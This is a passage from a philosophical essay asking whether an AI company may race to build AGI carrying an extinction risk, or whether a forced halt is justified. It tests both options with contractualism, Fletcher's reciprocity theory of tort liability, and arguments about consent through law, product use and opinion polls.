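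The ex ante and ex post views disagree about Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Falling aircraft parts give each of ten million people, including Jeb, a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. On the ex ante view, Jeb's complaint is about a tiny risk, and the travellers' loss if nobody could fly is greater. On the ex post view, somebody is almost certain to lose an arm, which is worse than having to take the train, so air travel is wrong unless the victim gets very generous compensation. Endörfer prefers the ex post view partly because the ex ante view has trouble explaining why it would be callous to give Jeb fifty cents in advance instead of $500,000 after an accident. To a risk-neutral person, fifty cents now is worth the same as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000.

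If everyone had the same prospects, A would fail the ex ante test. Each person would gain a quarter of a point of safety from having the medicines early but lose a whole point to AI, so nobody would have reason to prefer the race.

Real people's prospects differ. Suppose an old patient has a 20% chance of dying during the ten years for lack of the medicines, which would give her five more years. Waiting would take about one year off her life expectancy. A healthy child with eighty years ahead of her would be one percentage point safer if A waits, which is worth about 0.8 of a year. Each has reason to reject the policy that suits the other. If contractualists side with the larger complaint, they narrowly favor the patient, and A may race. If the medicines would give the patient only three more years, her loss falls to 0.6 of a year, and A must wait. The number of people on each side makes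 no difference, even if there are a hundred such children for every such patient, because complaints are not added together on this view.

A does better on some ex post views, for the odd reason that its system will most likely injure no one, whereas falling aircraft parts will almost certainly injure someone. The system has a 2% chance of killing everybody and a 98% chance of killing nobody, so the expected toll of 160 million deaths is not a possible outcome. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, discusses a similar case. A philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that cuts the chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. On average the research saves fifty lives. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up different people's complaints must save the ten, because each of them is almost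 sure to die without treatment, while each of the 100 million has only a very weak complaint because the catastrophe is so unlikely.

The same reasoning helps A. The 20 million people who would die waiting for its medicines have complaints at nearly full strength, while each of the 8 billion has a complaint of death at 1% strength. When complaints are compared one against one, each patient's is stronger, so A may race.

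Whether A can rely on this depends on how strictly a theorist rejects adding up complaints. Many allow some adding if the smaller complaints are strong enough to count beside the larger one. Curran's test is that a smaller burden counts only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear it to save someone else from the larger one. A passer-by must cross a fairly dangerous road to save a choking child because his own risk is tiny, so tiny risks don't count. But hardly anyone would say that he must accept a 1% chance of death. If he may refuse that, complaints at 1% strength do count, and 8 billion of them come to 80 million expected deaths against the patients' 20 million, so A has to wait. Curran's ten patients take priority because the research changes each person's risk by only one part in two million, whereas the risk that A adds is 20,000 times greater.

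Contractualists needn't accept that dying for lack of a medicine and dying because of A's system are the same burden, as all these comparisons assume. Endörfer notes that the philosopher Rahul Kumar also allows people to object to a type of conduct whatever its consequences, and "you gambled with my life" looks like an objection of that kind. It is hard to say how much this objection adds to a one-point risk.

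### A system that works to each person's advantage

Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Traffic comes close to meeting this condition, since ambulances and delivery vans serve the pedestrians they endanger and many of its risks are what the legal scholar George Fletcher calls reciprocal. The condition requires a justification for exposing each person, but it doesn't give everyone a veto, which would block almost any large project.

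On this account, A may be able to justify the risk to the old patient, who gains more from early medicines than she loses to AI, but not to the child. In the contractualist comparison, the patient's gain could justify the child's exposure, but here the person who runs the risk must also get the advantage. An average benefit isn't enough. Someone whose country can't afford the medicines bears the full extra point of risk and gets nothing for it, so even if the medicines saved 8 million lives a year, A would still have to get them to her.

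Even if A compared racing with a world that never builds AGI, so that all the medicines counted in favour of racing, the benefit would come too late for most people now alive. The medicines lower the average person's risk of death by 0.025 percentage points a year, so they would take eighty years to offset a 2% risk, and most people now alive would be dead by then.

The condition also applies to C, which matters for the parity argument. C's forced halt exposes everyone to a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people, or about a one in 8,000 chance of dying in that war. In return, the child's risk from AI falls by one percentage point. The old patient gets the war risk and a ten-year wait for medicine she may not live to see. So a defender of the halt who relies on Hansson against A also has to explain why the halt is acceptable to her.

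### If nothing goes wrong

A's system has a 98% chance of being safe. The physicists who tested the first nuclear bomb were in a similar position, and it isn't obvious that they did anything to the people living nearby by taking a risk that never materialized.

Claire Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, holds that a risk is itself a harm, which she calls a risk-harm to distinguish it from the outcome-harm that may follow. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, illustrates her view with an airline that lets a full plane take off with technical defects that could stop an engine. On Finkelstein's view, even if the plane lands safely, the increased risk of death during the flight harmed every passenger.

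Stephen Perry replied that talk of risk mostly reflects ignorance. Suppose a toxin in a workshop's air gives a quarter of the men there a severe lung disease. Each man either has the trait that makes him vulnerable or lacks it, and those who lack it were never in danger. On this view, if A's system is safe, nobody was ever in danger from it, just as the atmosphere was never going to catch fire. Thomas Rowe, in "Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?" (2021), also concludes that risks are not harms, because a risk alone doesn't interfere with a person's interests the way a harm does.

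But an act can wrong people without harming them, and Perry thinks risky acts sometimes do. John Oberdiek agrees, and explains the wrong as a loss of safe options. Hidden traps in a field, for example, leave a walker fewer safe paths across it, even if she never learns about them. Steigleder objects that the immune workers lose no safe options, and that roadworks close many routes without wronging pedestrians. The point about the workers also applies to A, whose system removes no safe options if it is safe and all of them if it is deadly. So on Oberdiek's account, people have a complaint only if the system is deadly, and then they won't be alive to make it.

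Steigleder's own answer seems more useful here. A man finds a pistol on a table, doesn't know whether it is loaded, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so the companion was never in danger. The man still should not have done it, because what a person ought to do depends on what it was reasonable to assume at the time. (Thomson's essay raises a similar problem about a person who gives someone a pill, believing it is medicine when it is poison.) Steigleder concludes that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. Whether A wrongs anyone then depends on whether getting medicines earlier is a sufficient reason for the risk.

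This matters more when the risk is extinction than when it comes from a pistol. If only actual harm gave people a complaint, nobody could ever hold A to account, because a safe system harms nobody and a deadly one leaves no survivors. Any complaint against A has to rest on the risk itself, and people have to make it before they know the outcome. Likewise, C can't excuse a halt that risked a war by pointing out that no war broke out.

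With the invented figures, the tests give these verdicts on A:

| Test | May A race now instead of waiting? | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | No: 160 million against 100 million | The medicines preventing fewer than 8 million deaths a year |
| Right against risks above a threshold | No | Where the threshold lies, though 2% is above any likely one |
| Smith's right against normal harms | Probably not | Whether a catastrophe would need a special explanation |
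| Compensation | No | Whether A could pay everyone in advance |
| Ex ante contractualism | Close | How much the sickest patients stand to gain |
| Ex post contractualism | Yes if complaints never add up, otherwise no | Whether a 1% chance of death counts beside a near-certain one |
| Hansson's condition | No | Whether every exposed person comes out ahead |

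## Whether the risk runs both ways

Two careful drivers who collide usually owe each other nothing, and one explanation is that each was endangering the other to about the same extent. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) uses that idea as the basis for a theory of tort law, which decides when someone must pay for injuring another person. On Fletcher's account, people must accept the risks they all impose on one another, and nobody owes compensation when such a risk causes an injury. But a person can recover if her injury comes from what Fletcher calls a nonreciprocal risk, one "greater in degree and different in order" compared with those she imposes on the injurer. His underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

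### The reservoir, the ship and the aircraft

Fletcher tried his test on two old cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (the shared surname is a coincidence), which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a man filled a new reservoir on his own land, and the water broke into an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was legal, and the law didn't hold him responsible for his contractors' carelessness, but the courts still made him pay for the damage. One judge called his use of the land "non-natural". Fletcher thinks the better explanation is that, in mining country, a reservoir exposed the neighbours to a danger unlike any they posed to its owner. In a textile district full of mills and dams, each owner would have threatened the others with flooding, and the reservoir's owner would have owed nothing.

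In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case of 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock and did $500 of damage. The court agreed that staying was reasonable but still made the ship's owner pay. Fletcher's explanation is again that the ship put the dock at risk, while the dock did not put the ship at a similar risk. If two sailors had tied up to the same buoy, each would have risked scraping the other's hull, and neither would have had a claim.

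Aircraft accidents can lead to both results. Homeowners pose no danger to planes overhead, so a pilot who crashes into a house must pay however carefully he flew. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so after a mid-air collision a pilot pays only if he flew negligently and so added to the ordinary danger. The negligent pilot's case also clears up an ambiguity in Fletcher's phrase. The risk he creates differs from other pilots' only in size, so a large enough difference in degree can make a risk nonreciprocal by itself.

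None of these results depends on whether the activity was worth its risks. Under the rival theory, which Fletcher calls the paradigm of reasonableness, that is the only question, and the victim gets nothing if the benefits of a risk exceed its costs. Fletcher's example is streetcars that occasionally jump the tracks. Better rails would raise fares, so society may be better off accepting occasional accidents, and the injured bystander in effect bears the loss that keeps other people's fares low. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher traced this theory to utilitarianism and his own to Kant.

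The two tests can disagree in the invented example. Suppose A's medicines would prevent 9 million deaths a year instead of 2 million. Waiting ten years would then lead to 170 million expected deaths and racing to 160 million, so racing would be reasonable and, on that test, its victims would have no claim. Under the reciprocity test, a person who imposes no comparable risk on A has as strong a claim at 9 million as at 2 million. The tests can also disagree in the other direction. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, gives the example of speeding on California freeways, which may do more harm than good but is common enough for the drivers' risks to cancel out.

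### Four pairs

A and B are like two pilots in the same airspace. Each is building a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone who works for the other, so neither can complain of the other's risk unless the other is far more reckless. If every company in the race skimped on safety, they might still have no claims against one another, because Fletcher allows that negligent drivers could count as a community of their own, with offsetting risks.

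A might add that B forced it to race. Fletcher excuses people who act under compulsion, such as a New York cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman and left it rolling towards a crowd, but not people who created the emergency themselves. A company that joined a race already under way didn't create it, but it chose to enter, whereas the cab driver didn't choose to be threatened. Fletcher also excuses unavoidable ignorance, but companies whose heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI can't claim that excuse.

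The risks between the United States and China also look reciprocal, since AGI built in either country could kill everyone in the other. But under Fletcher's theory, people lose their claims through their own conduct, because they waive some of their security when they take up a risky activity. A government may be able to waive its own complaint this way. It's much less clear that it can waive the complaint of a citizen who had no say, and it certainly can't waive the complaints of people outside both countries, who make up most of the world's population.

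A paying user is a harder case. Fletcher sets aside injuries between buyers and sellers because a seller can spread the cost of accidents over its customers through the price, which changes what is fair. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, defends the principle that those who profit from a risky activity, including a product's buyers, should bear its costs. So a subscriber to an AI model might fairly bear some of the cost when the model gives somebody bad medical advice. But she imposes nothing like a 2% risk of death on A, and extinction would also kill people who had never subscribed. Whether she agreed to that risk by subscribing is a question about consent, not reciprocity.

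The simplest case is a farmer who uses no AI. She keeps chickens, and one of them could pass a new strain of flu to humans and start a pandemic. Suppose this gives everyone, including A's engineers, a one-in-a-billion chance of death. The risk A imposes on her is 20 million times greater, which puts her in the position of the mine owner below the reservoir. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Fletcher's framework has already led to calls for strict liability for AI, under which developers would pay for harm even when they had been careful.

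### How broadly to describe a risk

The test depends on deciding which risks are of the same kind, and Fletcher concedes that this is a matter of judgment. The risks from one neighbor's dog and another's cat seem to offset each other. It is harder to say whether the risks from a car and a bicycle do, or whether baseball in the street and quail hunting in the woods pose the same kind of risk because both are sports that send objects through the air.

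Hurd thinks this difficulty defeats the theory. In one of her examples, one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that tends to pounce from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above", but so do golfers and people who keep pigeons. Any two activities have endless similarities and differences, and she sees no principled way to choose which similarities count.

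The farmer's claim doesn't depend on how the two activities are categorized. Someone could describe both her chickens and A's system as "activities that might start a global catastrophe", but A's system would still be 20 million times as risky. Hurd also presses the question of whose estimate of the risk to use, but the answer matters little here. If A were right that its system had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, that would still be a thousand times the risk from the chickens.

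How the risk is described matters more when the risks are closer in size. If South Korean companies built AGI, North Korea's government might complain that they were imposing a danger it doesn't impose in return. That is correct if the risk is described narrowly, as the danger of building AGI. But North Korea's nuclear weapons already threaten Seoul, so if the risk is described as "mass death from a powerful technology", each side threatens the other and the comparison depends on how likely each disaster is. A North Korean farmer controls no missiles, so she can make her complaint under either description.

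### The halt is nonreciprocal too

C's forced halt also creates a risk, the one-in-8,000 chance that the average person dies in a war it might start. The farmer imposes no comparable risk on C. If she can complain about A because the risk runs only one way, she can complain about C for the same reason.

C will point out that the halt also cuts her risk of dying from AI by one percentage point. But under Fletcher's test, the usefulness of a risk does not affect the victim's claim. If it did, A's medicines would also have to count.

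So far this supports the weak conclusion of the parity argument, since a complaint about one-sided risk applies to both actors and so can't rule out only the halt. But the risks they impose aren't equal. A's 2% is 160 times the risk of dying in C's war. Even if deaths from ten years without the medicines also count as a risk that C imposes, A's risk is between seven and eight times as great.

*Vincent* is closer to C's position than the reservoir is. Two years earlier, a Vermont court had held a dock's owner liable because his servant untied a ship sheltering there in a storm. Together, the two decisions mean that a captain in an emergency may use another person's dock without permission but must pay for any damage. That is respectable precedent for the idea that lack of consent need not be decisive. However, the captains were risking damage to other people's docks, whereas C would be risking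 100 million lives.

Hurd notices a difference between *Vincent* and *Rylands* that also separates the two groups who would lose from what C does. The captain in *Vincent* saved his ship by the same act that damaged the dock, while the reservoir's owner in *Rylands* gained nothing from the flood and lost his water. The patients who go without new medicines are like the dock owner, because C gains time for safety research by holding back the systems that would have helped them. The people who would die in the war are like the miner, because C doesn't want the war and gets nothing from it. Fletcher's test would give both groups a claim, but the reasoning in *Vincent*, which was about gaining at someone else's expense, applies much more naturally to the patients.

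A's claim against C is weaker. Fletcher says a victim who imposes an excessive risk of his own can't recover, because the two risks offset each other again. A exposes C to a 2% chance of death, so it has a weak claim to compensation if the halt ruins its business. This somewhat supports the strong conclusion, but only against A, and only by removing a claim to money. It doesn't show that C may use force, and it doesn't affect the claims of the farmer and the patients. If C bombed a data centre with engineers inside, A could also reply that a deliberate attack is different in kind from a risk spread over everyone. Fletcher treats an intentional blow as a sharp jump in risk aimed at one person.

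### Whether one-sidedness matters in itself

Some philosophers doubt that nonreciprocity has any moral weight. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling rationale for it in fairness, standing or causation. He argues that two other considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity.

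The farmer's complaint against A stands whether Fletcher or Slavny is right. A can avoid the risk by not building, while she can't avoid it at all, and A's shareholders would take the profits. The choice between the two views matters more for C. Avoidability counts against C as it does against A, because C could also avoid imposing its risk and the farmer can't escape a war. But the main benefit of the halt, a lower risk of extinction, goes to everyone alive, including her. The halt therefore looks better on Slavny's view than under Fletcher's test, at least to people who were never going to get the medicines.

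Gregory Keating's *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000) offers the kind of rationale that Slavny says is missing. When careful drivers impose equal risks on one another for equally good reasons, each gives up the same amount of security and gains the same amount of freedom. A nonreciprocal risk makes this exchange unequal. The farmer gives up security so that A can build AGI, and her matching right to build AGI is of no use to her. This seems a good answer to the charge that one-sidedness is morally arbitrary, but it concedes that the unfairness lies in how burdens and benefits are distributed, which is close to Slavny's second consideration.

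Keating also disagrees with Fletcher. He thinks the distribution of harm matters more than the distribution of risk, because drivers may share the danger equally while a crash maims only one of them. In an extinction, by contrast, everyone would suffer the same harm, so the unfairness would have to lie in who stood to gain and who had created the danger.

Hurd also holds that imposing a risk is not wrong if no injury results ("No harm, no foul"), but Steigleder's example of the empty pistol is a hard case for that view.

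Hurd's other main objection is that if the unfairness lies in the risk, the ocelot's owner wrongs her neighbours as soon as she brings the animal home. She does them no further wrong if it mauls a child. Fletcher's view therefore implies that people should pay for imposing risks even if nobody is injured. Hurd considers this a problem because tort law has never worked that way and nobody could tally the risks from every dog, pond and tractor in a street. For AGI, the implication is welcome, because only payment in advance could reach the victims, and the risk is so much larger than the others that nobody needs to tally them.

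### From who pays to what is forbidden

Fletcher's test settles who should pay for an injury, not whether anybody must stop the activity that caused it. The reservoir was lawful, and Fletcher says that a violation of equal security does not entitle the victim to have the activity banned. Society may need some people to bear more than their share of risk, and tort law can protect them "by taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities". A could therefore admit that its risk is nonreciprocal, promise to pay for any harm, and carry on.

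The weak point in A's position is its promise to pay compensation, because A can't pay the dead. Fletcher treats compensation as a substitute for the security that the victim lost, so without it the argument for letting A proceed in exchange for payment loses its basis. Keating holds in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that it is reasonable to demand greater precautions against severe and irreparable injuries than against mild ones.

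However, irreparable harm can't be enough on its own to forbid an activity. Plane crashes kill people on the ground, and no payment brings them back, but hardly anyone thinks airlines should stop flying.

In his work on accident law, Keating supplies the missing condition, which is that imposing a nonreciprocal risk is reasonable only if permitting it leaves even those who fare worst better off in the long run. Very few Manhattan residents will ever drive a petrol tanker, which can explode and burn passers-by. But the city's taxis and deliveries depend on petrol, so even a resident without a car is better off with tankers on the streets. Keating also requires those who impose the risk to compensate anyone it injures, as a condition of being allowed to continue.

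This comes close to Hansson's requirement that a system of risks must work to the advantage of each person exposed, and it makes reciprocity a test of what is permissible. If the farmer can't afford the medicines, A fails this test for the same reason it failed Hansson's. A also can't meet the added condition of compensation.

C also has trouble passing this test, though for different people. The farmer gains from the halt, but the old patient may well lose, and C can't compensate the people a war would kill. Most of the world would survive C's war, however, so there would be people left to pay compensation and relatives left to receive it. C could also pay for other treatment for the patient from the day the halt began.

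## Whether legality, use or public opinion amounts to consent

If the mine owner had agreed to let his neighbour fill the reservoir, he would have had little to complain about when the water reached his mine. Consent can make a one-sided risk acceptable, so A could answer most of the complaints against it by showing that people have agreed to the race. It can't show that all 8 billion people have agreed, but it can point out that the law lets it build, that voters chose the governments that made the law, and that huge numbers of people use AI or own shares in the companies that make it.

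### What consent needs

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. Besides knowledge and the power to refuse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* requires that a patient be capable of making the decision, and her consent covers only what she agreed to. A man who lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer has not agreed to let the doctor touch him for some other purpose. The Prindle Institute, which publishes on practical ethics, makes the same point about a borrowed car: permission to take it on one errand does not cover every journey. So A has to show that people knew about the risk, that they could have refused it, and that they agreed to this risk and not merely to something connected with it. (Somebody would also have to decide for the world's two billion or so children.)

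People can consent to AGI even though nobody knows how dangerous it is, but not if what is known is hidden from them. Ethicists generally accept that volunteers for early drug trials can give informed consent before anyone has discovered the side effects. That consent fails if the researchers hide what they do know. If Coxon is right that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press, the public isn't getting the information it would need to consent.

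The power to refuse is harder to define, because people often agree to things when all their options are bad. The encyclopedia describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some ethicists think he has no real choice. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects is in much the same position, and nobody thinks her doctor wrongs her by prescribing it. One way to tell these cases from a robbery is to ask whether the person making the offer took a better option away. A robber who demands your money or your life takes away the option of keeping both, while the people running the trial didn't remove any better option. A resembles the robber, because people used to live without a 2% risk of dying from its system and now face it whatever they say to A.

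### What the law and the voters have approved

A breaks no law by building, but an act can be legal because an authority considered and approved it, or only because nobody has forbidden it. Suppose a council hears the neighbours' objections to a new factory and grants planning permission anyway. Somebody entitled to act for the neighbours has weighed the smoke and accepted it. If the same factory opens in a town without planning rules, it is just as legal, even though nobody has accepted the smoke.

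AGI is much closer to the factory without planning rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training a more powerful model, whereas a drug company needs approval before selling a new medicine.

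Someone might reply that the lawmakers knew about the danger, since they wrote statutes about it, and still chose not to ban the work. Choosing not to forbid something is closer to permission than silence is. But requiring companies to disclose how they handle a danger is not the same as accepting it, just as legislators who put warnings on cigarette packets were not endorsing smoking. California's 39 million people are also only about one in 200 of those at risk.

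Federal policy has moved closer to an endorsement. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 at which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Trump's signature is probably the nearest thing A has to official permission, but the arrangement he endorsed lets the companies police themselves and gives the public no way to refuse. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump's plan of March 2026 also sought to stop states from regulating AI, which would remove another place where people could object.

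Trump's election is weak evidence that Americans consented to the building of AGI, because an election settles hundreds of issues at once and AGI was not a main issue in the 2024 presidential race. Häggström thinks that democratic consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understood it, and he wrote in August 2025 that neither existed. Interest has grown since. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found concern about AI in both parties and a public "waiting to see what politicians will do", so voters have not yet decided.

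Even a landslide for an American candidate who promised to build AGI would settle the question of consent for only one country. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, less than 2% of the people an American AGI could kill. Görgen describes governments of the Global South watching from the sidelines. A Kenyan farmer can vote in Kenya, but Kenya's parliament can't stop an American AGI project, so her vote doesn't count as accepting or refusing the risk.

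### "Our use is our consent"

A may have a stronger argument from what people buy than from how they vote. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and more than a billion people now use AI. At its best, the argument is that these people know what they are paying for. The companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and newspapers have carried warnings about extinction since 2023. Customers can cancel at any time, and if enough of them did, the race to build AGI would lose much of its funding. How people spend their money is also often better evidence of what they accept than what they tell pollsters. Someone who pays for AI every month while complaining that it is moving too fast may mind less than she claims.

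The Vox reporter Sigal Samuel replied to this argument in *Objection 1* (2024). She writes that many users know little about AI's downsides, such as energy use so heavy that Google and Microsoft were going back on their climate pledges. Others use technology they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel says she would have left the social network X if it didn't seem important for a journalist. Even if using an AI product counts as consent to something, she argues, it doesn't count as consent to AGI. A person may want a good translation tool, or welcome AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, without wanting a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

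That last point was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. A translation tool is built for one task, but chatbots are general-purpose, and the companies treat each one as a step towards AGI. Today's subscriber is helping to pay for that project and may well know it, so A can fairly say that she has a weaker complaint than someone who pays nothing.

Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consenting to the risk of extinction, because users have no way to refuse that risk. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer, but a subscriber who cancels still bears the whole 2% risk of extinction. In a March 2026 survey by Quinnipiac University (2026), 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools, and they face the same risk as the heaviest users. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% have used a major AI tool, up from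 50% in November 2024. Even if that share reached 100%, nobody would be able to opt out of the risk.

Pressure at work makes use an even poorer sign of agreement. Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI* describes Anna, who works in human resources. Her job doesn't require AI, but her company promotes it in meetings, all-staff emails and talks with senior managers. Anna could probably say no, so her employer isn't coercing her in the philosophers' sense. But her use of AI reflects her view of her managers at least as much as her view of AI. People may have more effect when they refuse together. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* mentions Californian rideshare drivers who are organising against self-driving cars. A mass boycott might also slow the race to build AGI, but customers don't consent to that race by failing to join a boycott that nobody has called.

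John Locke defended an older version of the argument from use. Few people swear allegiance to their government, so in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) he had to explain why everyone else should obey it. He argued that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws for as long as they do so. A landowner who has given only this tacit consent can end it by giving up his land and leaving.

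David Hume replied, in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages isn't free to leave his country. We might as well claim, he wrote, that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off. The farmer who uses no AI is in a similar position to the sleeping man. She did nothing to take on the risk of AGI, and unlike the peasant, she couldn't escape it even if she were able to emigrate. Locke's argument depends on people being able to leave, so by his own reasoning it fails for AGI.

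Consent can be tacit in some settings. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest has agreed to the injection, because everyone in the room understands her silence as consent. There is no similar understanding that paying for a chatbot means accepting a risk of human extinction.

Investors come closer to informed consent than anybody else. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, securities law required it to give buyers a written description of the risks first, and nobody had to buy. But the buyers agreed only to risk their savings. Someone who turned the shares down kept her money and faced the same danger from AGI as the buyers. And no shareholder vote can waive the complaint of someone who owns no shares.

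### What the polls show

Americans have fairly consistently told pollsters that they want AI to slow down. In February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. By May, 71% said it was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov survey, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

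These questions leave out the possible downsides of slowing down. A Fox News poll of registered voters did better by offering a choice between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, though they agreed much less about who should regulate AI.

Fewer polls cover AGI or superintelligence, and campaigners commissioned some of those that do. The Future of Life Institute, which wants AI development to slow, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters wanted strong regulation, similar to the rules for medicines. A majority did not support building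 human-level AI until somebody could prove it safe and controllable.

In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it. Because the question combined the two measures, some of the 68% may have wanted only the pause.

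Support for banning more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred an outright ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The Sanders–Casar bill probably did well partly because people had no milder law to compare it with.

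The polls are strong evidence against A. If most people in the country with the leading AI companies want those companies to slow down, the public has hardly agreed to the race. The polls support C much less. Most Americans seem to want safety standards, which is a much weaker position than wanting one actor to stop the whole industry by force at some risk of war. Americans are also only about 4% of the people whose lives are at stake.

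A poll is also a poor way to give permission, because answering one commits nobody to anything. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told Samuel that policymakers should look to voters only for the direction they want society to go, not for the details of a solution. That seems the right use for these surveys, since they show what the public would probably like its representatives to aim for, and the representatives still have to decide.

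If opinion changed and 68% of the world wanted A to go ahead, the majority might be able to decide for everyone when someone has to decide, but the minority would still not have consented. Majorities bind everyone on taxes and speed limits, and the losers accept this partly because they can win next time, but they could not reverse an extinction. In Häggström's taxi, if two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge, most people would think the driver should let the third one out first, whereas nobody can get out of the risk from AGI.

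### The veto problem

If a majority can't consent for the rest, A requires everyone's agreement, which it will never get. Even if 99.9999% of people agreed, 8,000 would refuse. Almost every large project would fail the same test. *Risk Ethics* warns that under such a rule a few people could create "a society of stalemates", in which nobody could build an essential factory if one neighbour objected to the fumes.

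Häggström, drawing on Hansson, argues that giving everyone a veto would stop the technological progress that has made the world rich, but that without a veto some people will face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies.

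A patient who refuses surgery decides only about her own body, and the next patient can still have the operation. Nobody can refuse AGI only for herself. If a healthy child could veto it, she would also be deciding for an old patient who needs the medicines it would produce. So the kind of veto that protects hospital patients from having others decide for them would, if applied to AGI, let each person decide for everyone else.

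Climate engineering raises the same problem. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, the spraying would affect everyone alive and people not yet born. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Wong starts with explicit consent, which is practically impossible to get from everyone and logically impossible to get from people who don't exist yet. He then considers whether a looser kind of consent could work.

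Another kind is implied consent, which planners infer from the risks people already take. If the public tolerates one technology, they conclude that it would tolerate a new one that is equally dangerous. Wong doubts that anyone can measure such different dangers on one scale. He also notes that the method puts experts in charge, since whoever claims to know the true size of the risk can announce that the public has accepted it. A would have trouble finding a comparison. People put up with cars and chemical plants, but no technology they have knowingly accepted carries a 2% chance of killing everybody. Nuclear weapons may be the closest comparison, but very few people had a say in those either.

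Hypothetical consent means what people would agree to under fair conditions. It avoids the practical problems of asking everyone, but the argument then depends on the conditions the philosopher has chosen, and it would be simpler to defend those directly. Wong adds that a technology able to change how everyone lives bears on people's whole idea of a good life, and reasonable people disagree too deeply about that to accept one set of conditions. The contractualist test, which asks what nobody could reasonably reject, is much the same exercise. Its result for A was close, so A can't settle the question by announcing how everyone would have answered it.

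The veto problem also affects the parity argument. If everyone's agreement were necessary, A could never have begun, and C would have had no race to stop. The two would then not be equal, because C acts only against something that nobody had permission to start. But this assumes that leaving AGI unbuilt needs no one's permission, and the old patient may well ask why others should be free to withhold a medicine from her without asking her.

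### Democratic approval and the charge of tyranny

Häggström thinks companies need the collective consent of the population, given democratically. Going ahead without it looks like an injustice to him even if the AI turns out to be safe, because the AI would still transform every part of society. Lazar and Pascal take a similar view in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), asking whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. They call for "a democratic greenlight" from the public, not only safety rules for a project that companies have already chosen.

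Democratic approval would be easier to get than unanimous consent, and some countries already have ways to seek it. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), proposes a plan for including the public. She helps design citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. An assembly's members would know far more about AGI than someone answering a telephone poll, but they would still be deciding for everybody else, as a parliament does.

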